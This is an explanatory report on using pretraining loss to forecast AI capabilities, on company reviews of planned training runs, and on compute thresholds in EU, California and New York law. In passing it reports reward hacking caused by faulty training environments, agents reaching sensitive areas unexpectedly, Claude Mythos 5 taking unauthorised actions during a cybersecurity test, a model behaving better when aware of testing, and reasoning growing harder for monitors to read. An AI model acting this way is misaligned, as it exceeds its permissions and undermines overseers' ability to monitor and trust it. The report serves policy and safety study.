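Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 gives OpenAI's figures as log-perplexity, another name for loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the essay, links the GPT-3.5 figure to the first ChatGPT's fluent conversation.

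Most of the fall in loss was recent. Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and at the faster rate OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months. A forecaster can estimate that date without knowing which capabilities will come with it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

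Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross them until they understand their models' behaviour better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that developers would also need better monitoring tools, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought. They would agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

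Loss is useful in such a scheme because it sums up broad ability in one number, and models don't reach a perfect score on it, as they do on many benchmarks. A fall in loss may also be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, while there is still time to change or postpone that stage.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the essay mentions perplexity as a measure of progress. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this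 a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could stop a developer, though only once someone puts a number on the threshold.

### Equal loss, different scores

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in a Chinese technology publication, gives the numbers behind his charts. The charts compare loss with a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

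| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Their pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A forecaster who predicted o3's pretraining loss perfectly and converted it to a score based on GPT-4o's loss and score would have missed the whole gain.

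A limit on loss alone could also have stopped the wrong model. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. GPT-4.5's low loss was still informative, since reinforcement learning might have improved GPT-4.5 more than it improved the model behind o3. But the loss indicated what developers could build from GPT-4.5, not what it could already do.

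The score rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, with no visible change in loss. The pattern continued in 2026, when loss was falling again. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6 while loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than an unreleased model from August (177.4 against 175.8) despite having a higher loss (0.243 against 0.238).

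These comparisons don't show how much of each gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from other changes. The index also depends on how testers run the models. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. That could distort comparisons between the two companies' models, but it matters less when comparing GPT-4o with o3, because OpenAI developed both.

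Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Progress sped up during those years, according to Epoch AI, which runs the original index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

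The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before but capability indices showed no comparable acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR suggested on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model with a much lower loss might gain less from long reasoning than its predecessors did, and its score would rise less than its loss suggests. METR put this forward in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who had fitted a conversion from loss to score on models from 2022 to 2025 would have forecast scores that were too low in the earlier period and probably too high in 2026.

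### Why the two curves differ in height

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of different companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's chart, while GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Claude 1's much lower loss therefore doesn't show that it predicts better than a model more than three years newer.

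The units differ partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each make a total error of 200 bits on the same file of 1,000 characters. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, the losses are 0.8 and 1.0 bits per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead puts both losses in the same unit, at 0.2 bits per character.

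The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI measured loss on its own source code, and some text is more predictable than others. A shared limit would need a common test set that no developer had trained on, and companies would have to trust one another's measurements on it.

Even the shape of a single company's curve may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the sharp bend in 2026 came from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI calls its test set small. Ord also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress.

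### What a limit on loss would encourage

Kaplan also objects that a developer could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. According to 机器之心, it could do this by changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) falls at the end of pretraining, training on objectives besides next-token prediction, or using training text that differs in format from the test text. Customers never see pretraining loss, so a worse figure doesn't hurt the company. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching the lie.

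If two training methods lead to equally good products but one has a higher loss, a limit on loss gives a developer a reason to choose that one, even without any intent to cheat. Loss also becomes less useful for forecasting ability, because the old relation between the two no longer holds.

The limit would also make reinforcement learning more attractive. A company that isn't allowed to improve its pretrained models can take a smaller, cheaper one and train it much harder in the reinforcement learning stage. It could even move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

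Kaplan thinks this shift could make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rules for reward), and a mistake in even one can lead to reward hacking. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. As evidence that better pretraining helps, he gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at the same time. Models with stronger pretraining had lower, and therefore better, scores: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of increasing pretraining strength.

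Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The audit also didn't compare a small model after intense reinforcement learning with a large one after a moderate amount, which is the choice a limit would create.

There is also an argument for limiting pretraining. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan acknowledges the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors, and he judges it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.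 No published experiment has settled which risk is greater.

The objections apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki mentioned "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies therefore agree on more than it might seem from the exchange. But most of the measures Kaplan adds require a model that has had at least some reinforcement learning, so they come too late for a decision about whether to start pretraining.

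### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

If developers did stop at a certain loss, how much would progress slow? Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, an AI safety group, made an estimate from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured each pretrained model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for the different ways they split text. He then fitted a linear formula:

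ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here c is how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. Ivanov found a rise of 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the share of progress that continued at a fixed loss was

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52,

or 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

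The formula accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or a mixture of texts instead of code, which is some evidence against Ord's objection about code. Looking at only one company's models could change the result more, though not beyond the margin of error.

Nineteen models is a small sample, however, and the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months. That includes reinforcement learning, but it could also include training on the output of stronger models, which may not be available to a company already at the frontier. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be the same for closed models, especially under a real limit, when companies would put all their effort into the remaining methods. He also leaves aside the possibility of inflating the loss. His extreme example is a model that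 never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

### Predicting the return on reinforcement learning

Forecasters would miss less if they could extrapolate the second stage of training as they do the first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

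score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

- R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the method would approach with unlimited compute.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues found that, when the training method was stable, a curve fitted to the earlier part of a run could predict the score at 100,000 chip-hours. They also found that some choices of method changed the ceiling on a model's score, while many others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. A developer who compares two methods only in short runs may therefore pick the one with the lower ceiling.

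The ceiling is hard to estimate from a short run. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts at 20 per cent and B is 1. The first curve has a ceiling of 70 per cent and an M of 10,000 hours, and the second has a ceiling of 90 per cent and an M of 14,000 hours. The two curves stay within half a percentage point of each other over the first 2,000 hours, but at 100,000 hours the first reaches about 65 per cent and the second about 81 per cent.

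This method can help a developer decide whether to continue a reinforcement learning run. It is less useful before pretraining, because R₀ comes from a model that doesn't exist yet. It also predicts scores on tasks like those used in the training, whereas Mythos Preview's skill at hacking arose from training on other tasks.

### How much to add to a forecast

A forecaster who predicts a score from loss can allow for later gains in points or in compute. Based on Ivanov's estimate, the forecaster would add about 7 ECI points, or 9 to be cautious, for each year between the models used to fit the conversion and the date people will use the new model. But that estimate is an average over a period when most developers already had reasoning models. When reasoning models were new, OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the scale in about a year, between GPT-4o and o3. A developer that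 plans a substantially new kind of reinforcement learning should also consider a result about 20 points above its forecast.

No one has shown how to convert ECI points into a success rate on a particular dangerous task, so for a single test it may be easier to express the margin in compute. Using the range from Davidson and colleagues, a forecaster can repeat the forecast as if the planned run had 5 and then 20 times its actual compute. In the toy forecast of loss and scores, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP scored 1 per cent on the worrying test. A gain worth 5 times the compute raises that score to 25 per cent, and a gain worth 20 times raises it to 84 per cent. The margins in points and in compute partly cover the same improvements, so a forecaster should use whichever suits the test and not add them together.

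Forecasts should give separate figures for basic and better elicitation, because a single adjusted number would obscure how much performance depends on the people using the model. In the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, better elicitation raised the predicted score on software repairs by 33 percentage points. Decisions about safeguards should use the higher forecast, since a determined attacker will work to get the most out of the model. If that forecast crosses a capability threshold, the developer should prepare the safeguards before the training run rather than wait for a test to confirm it.

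The margin also has to grow with the time a model stays in use. A company that hosts its model can test it again when a better tool or prompting method appears, and restrict access if necessary. Once the company releases the weights, others can keep improving the model for years, and the company cannot withdraw it.

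## How developers review a planned training run

A forecast that a model will cross a capability threshold matters only if someone can act on it before the run begins. A planned-run review is the closest thing in AI development to a design review. A group examines the plan, the forecast and the safeguards, then decides whether a training run may start or continue, and on what conditions.

### Risk work before the final run

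*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that much of the work of reviewing a planned training run doesn't require the finished model. The framework comes from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI and borrows methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set it for AI too. Until they do, developers should write down their own figure, because a developer without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what that level is.

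The developer next builds a risk model, which breaks the path from a capability to a harm into steps that experts can quantify. The developer might ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by 10 percentage points. The developer can then test models on that task and relate the results to a known risk outside the laboratory.

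Finally, the developer sets thresholds in pairs. One is a test score that indicates danger, and the other is a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second, and if they can't, development stops until they can. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and the test score, the risk model gives the strength of safeguard it needs. A very simple risk model would be

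yearly risk = chance of a serious attack without safeguards × share of misuse attempts that the safeguards miss.

Suppose the tolerated risk of a serious attack is 1 per cent a year. Experts estimate that, without safeguards, the risk would be 5 per cent with a model that can complete 20 per cent of a set of practice break-ins, and 20 per cent with one that can complete 80 per cent. To keep the risk within the limit, safeguards would have to stop at least 80 per cent of attempts with the weaker model and 95 per cent with the stronger one.

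Developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, and Campos and colleagues note that the main thing developers can vary is the model's capability. Reviewers therefore need the power to shrink or refuse a run.

The developer can do all of this before the final run, and can also use scaling laws to predict which safeguards it will need. Later, it still has to measure the test scores and have people attack the model without a fixed list of risks, in case the risk model is incomplete. For example, a risk model for biology might cover only what the model learned in training and leave out what it can pick up from long documents in its prompt, which was a weakness of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

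A smaller company may not need the full review process yet. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier, starts with preliminary tests that take few resources. It sets a threshold for general capability and "pre-hazard" thresholds that come before those for hazardous capabilities.

### What the reviewers need in front of them

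Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose before a frontier run. The list would serve equally well for an internal review:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute;
- a description of the pretraining data, including any biological sequence data and any steps against data poisoning;
- the expected capability level, and whether it comes near a risk threshold;
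- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during the run;
- the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of the cluster;
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Belfield points out that companies already hold this information, so writing it down costs little compared with the run. A review should also list the forecast's error range, the safeguards that will be ready by each date, and the conditions for stopping.

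The file below is for an invented run. Its forecasts use the formulas from the toy forecast of loss and scores, and its thresholds come from the practice break-ins above.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model and compute | 200 billion weights, 8.3 trillion tokens, 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips and dates | 10,000 chips for 29 days from 1 March |
| Data | Web text and code; hazardous biology filtered out, published exploits left in |
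| Forecast loss | 0.946, give or take 0.010 |
| Forecast score, pretrained model | 1% (range 0.4 to 3) |
| Forecast score with later gains worth 5 times the compute | 25% (range 11 to 47) |
| Forecast score with later gains worth 20 times the compute | 84% (range 65 to 93) |
| Thresholds | 20% and 80% of practice break-ins |
| Safeguards required | Stop 80% of misuse attempts at the lower threshold, 95% at the upper |
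| Safeguards today | Stop 88% in tests; outside audit of weight security due on 15 February |
| Testers | One internal team and one outside organisation, six weeks each |
| Pause the run if | Loss falls below 0.936, a checkpoint completes 10% of break-ins, or someone finds a way to steal the weights |

A reviewer can check some of these entries against one another. Belfield suggests checking that the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability are in proportion. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at 6 × weights × tokens, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP here. Ten thousand chips that each manage a quadrillion operations a second, and spend 40 per cent of their time on useful work, would take about 29 days to do this. If the team had booked the chips for 60 days, the reviewer should ask what the other 31 were for.

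The reviewer can also calculate how much compute a model would need to reach each threshold. The toy formulas give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the lower threshold and 1.8 × 10²⁶ for the upper, which are 4.4 times and about 18 times the compute of the planned run. Reasoning, tools and better prompts can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so they could take the planned model past the lower threshold and possibly the upper one.

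It would be sensible to start pretraining if the security audit finds no serious gap, and to hold the reinforcement learning until the safeguards stop 95 per cent of misuse attempts. The pretrained model should score well below the lower threshold, which leaves time to improve the safeguards. The weights need to be secured sooner, because anyone who stole the pretrained model could do the remaining training themselves.

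Most of this file describes things that exist on the day of the review, such as chips, data, contracts and safeguards. The capability entries are forecasts, and they cover only break-ins.

### OpenAI's procedure for reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 set out the review as a sequence of duties for named people. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also announced a pause in training its latest model that day, after agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

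The fullest description of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team writes a safety case. Among other things, it covers how the team has looked for faulty training environments that would reward cheating.
2. Someone from outside that team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
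3. The training team has to answer the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. The leaders in charge of the run remain accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

Approval can lapse if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The company then has to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

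The dissenting report goes further than the independent design check in NIST's framework because the dissenter has to argue against the case. For the invented file, the dissenter might challenge the 88 per cent figure. If the safeguards stop 88 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 72 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the safeguards stop 95 per cent, the chance is still 40 per cent. The training team would have to reply, perhaps by closing an account after two blocked attempts and showing how hard it is to open another.

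Safety cases for training are also newer than safety cases for products. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case by whether a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, which it takes to include design, training and fine-tuning. A developer can test a finished model, but to justify a training run it has to rely on forecasts, evidence from earlier models and tests of the safeguards.

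OpenAI's reviewers have more evidence than they would before pretraining, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. They can measure the model's loss instead of predicting it, and test what it can already do. But by the time of the review, the company has paid for pretraining and has weights that someone could steal. The guidelines require no similar case before pretraining.

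### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation of models called for a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would postpone the run further if necessary.

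Earlier pauses had followed incidents. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. In November, according to Amodei, there had been no incident and no credible concern that one had occurred.

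The company could make this decision without knowing what the new model would be able to do. It needed only a rough expectation that the model would be more capable than the last one, and a judgement that the safeguards weren't good enough for such a model. Weight security consists of locks, permissions, software and staff procedures, which reviewers can inspect before the model has any capabilities, so in that respect the decision was an ordinary design review that planned for an attacker who is hard to stop.

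Alignment is harder to inspect in advance. Reviewers can look at the training environments and at how well the methods worked on earlier models, but they can't observe the behaviour of an untrained model. Six weeks may also be short for an alignment review. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development.

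Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and planned to use the chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that a deception on so public a matter would probably lead to a whistleblower coming forward. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a safety delay from a normal gap between runs, and the passage announcing the delay contains no measurable standard for judging whether Anthropic was ready to start.

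### How firmly developers promise a review

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assessing the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". Many have since published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three of these frameworks, found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. But they typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment, so a developer following one could start a training run without having formally reviewed it.

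In December 2025, SaferAI researchers used 65 criteria to score twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative risk tolerance or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

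SaferAI's criteria follow the four parts of its own framework, so the low totals partly reflect how few companies had adopted its approach. The missing pause levels are still a serious gap by any standard, because without one, reviewers have no agreed point at which to refuse a planned run. The scores also measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

OpenAI's formal commitments still focus on finished models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for assessing and reducing severe risks to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so the process does not cover a planned run. The safety case for training is instead based on the September guidelines, which OpenAI describes as initial and expects to change. The company says it is working on a framework to codify them.

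### When the company judges its own run

Everyone with a veto in OpenAI's procedure works for OpenAI. The head of research and the chief scientist also have some of the strongest reasons to want the next model. A reviewer could justify approval from a file like the one above, for instance by using the 25 per cent forecast instead of the 84 per cent one.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, and that he thinks its rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

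The other account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that month. One of them had helped to lead its work on safety cases. They write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and, according to the Associated Press, denied that it was about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the fear would matter whoever is right, because a dissenting report is worth little if its author worries about being dismissed for it.

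One reply is to separate the roles within the company. Campos and colleagues would give each risk an owner, have the board oversee how senior managers decide about risk, and set up an audit function independent enough to challenge them. OpenAI's guidelines do some of this by opening safety cases to internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, and giving auditors enough access to check the contents. Separating roles protects against carelessness and haste, but less well against a decision the whole leadership wants.

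Another is to bring in outsiders. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could find out whether the chips meant for pretraining in November stood idle or went to other work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Korbak and colleagues also ask OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside auditors. None of these arrangements lets an outsider veto a run.

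Under Belfield's proposal, a developer publishes its expected capabilities, thresholds and testing arrangements before a run, so anyone can later compare them with what happened without access to the company. They can check, for example, whether the outside testers got their six weeks and whether the model was as capable as the developer predicted. Such a record can't stop a bad run, but it can reveal a pattern of low forecasts. Companies may object that publishing dates and compute figures would help their rivals, and that security details could help a thief. Belfield would let them give such details only to trusted bodies such as their home government.

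Amodei's reply relies partly on competition. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice in the industry is "woefully inadequate", so copying the leader isn't enough. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they followed every rule.

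## Legal duties before training and compute thresholds

A company can drop its own review procedure at any time, so governments have begun to write some duties into law. Lawmakers can't base a duty that starts before training on the model's measured capabilities, because there is no trained model to measure. They could use a forecast, but the developer would make the forecast. Most laws use training compute instead, because the developer knows it roughly in advance and an outsider can check the figure against the size of the cluster and the length of the run.

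### The European Union's duty to notify

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, a provider can know this before training ends because training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute.

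In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission asks providers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. The total includes pretraining, later stages such as reinforcement learning, and the compute spent on generating artificial training data. Providers may use any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. The guidelines describe two. One is the usual rule of thumb, 6 × weights × tokens, and the other counts the work of the chips:

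compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

For the invented run of 10,000 chips and 29 days, counting chips gives 1.002 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the rule of thumb gives 9.96 × 10²⁴, so only the first estimate exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. Reinforcement learning would take the total over the threshold under either estimate. If the team realised this on 1 February, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before the run starts.

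The provider can start training without permission or a reply. It may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but these powers cover the model's availability on the market, not the training run. The Act also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company that never meant to release a model in the EU might therefore not have to give notice.

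These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and protect the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice, signed by most of the leading Western developers, sets out how. A signatory must have a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The signatory also runs lighter tests at points it chooses during development, and continues only if it judges the risks acceptable. The full report on the model is due by release.

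The Code is therefore the only rule now in force that makes a forecast part of a developer's documentation. But the forecast covers the company's future models in general, and the developer in the example could deliver its first framework on 15 March, two weeks after training began.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a compute threshold ten times as high. According to the National Law Review, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

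SB 53's enacted definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has initiated the training of a model of that size and intends to use that much compute, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a run. In a bill analysis from the California Legislature, supporters described the bill more narrowly, as applying only to companies that "have trained" such a model.

That change of status brings few duties that apply to the training run itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights and decides whether to deploy a model. It doesn't have to notify the state before a run, and its report on a new model is due only when it releases the model. Between the run and the release, it must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models,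 normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

An earlier version of the bill would have required more, but legislators changed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The state's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting by January 2027.

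*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. This approach makes sense when nobody is sure which rules would work. It also means that a company can legally start training without a security review if its framework doesn't include one.

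New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 aligned its definitions with California's. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

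### The federal duty that President Trump revoked

For about 15 months, the United States required companies to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" training of powerful models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act. Companies also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous.

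In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on training runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described the federal approach since then as mainly voluntary.

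| Rule | Compute threshold | What the developer owes | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Same | Framework with forecasts, tests | Framework within four weeks of the notice, tests during development | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published framework, report on each frontier model | Framework once the company is a large frontier developer, report by release | In force |
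| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much as in California | Much as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biology) | Notice of planned runs, test results | Before and during training | Revoked |

None of these rules requires a developer to ask for permission to train or to have an outsider examine the plan. The EU's notice is the only one in force that can reach a regulator before a training run starts.

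### Compute as a first filter

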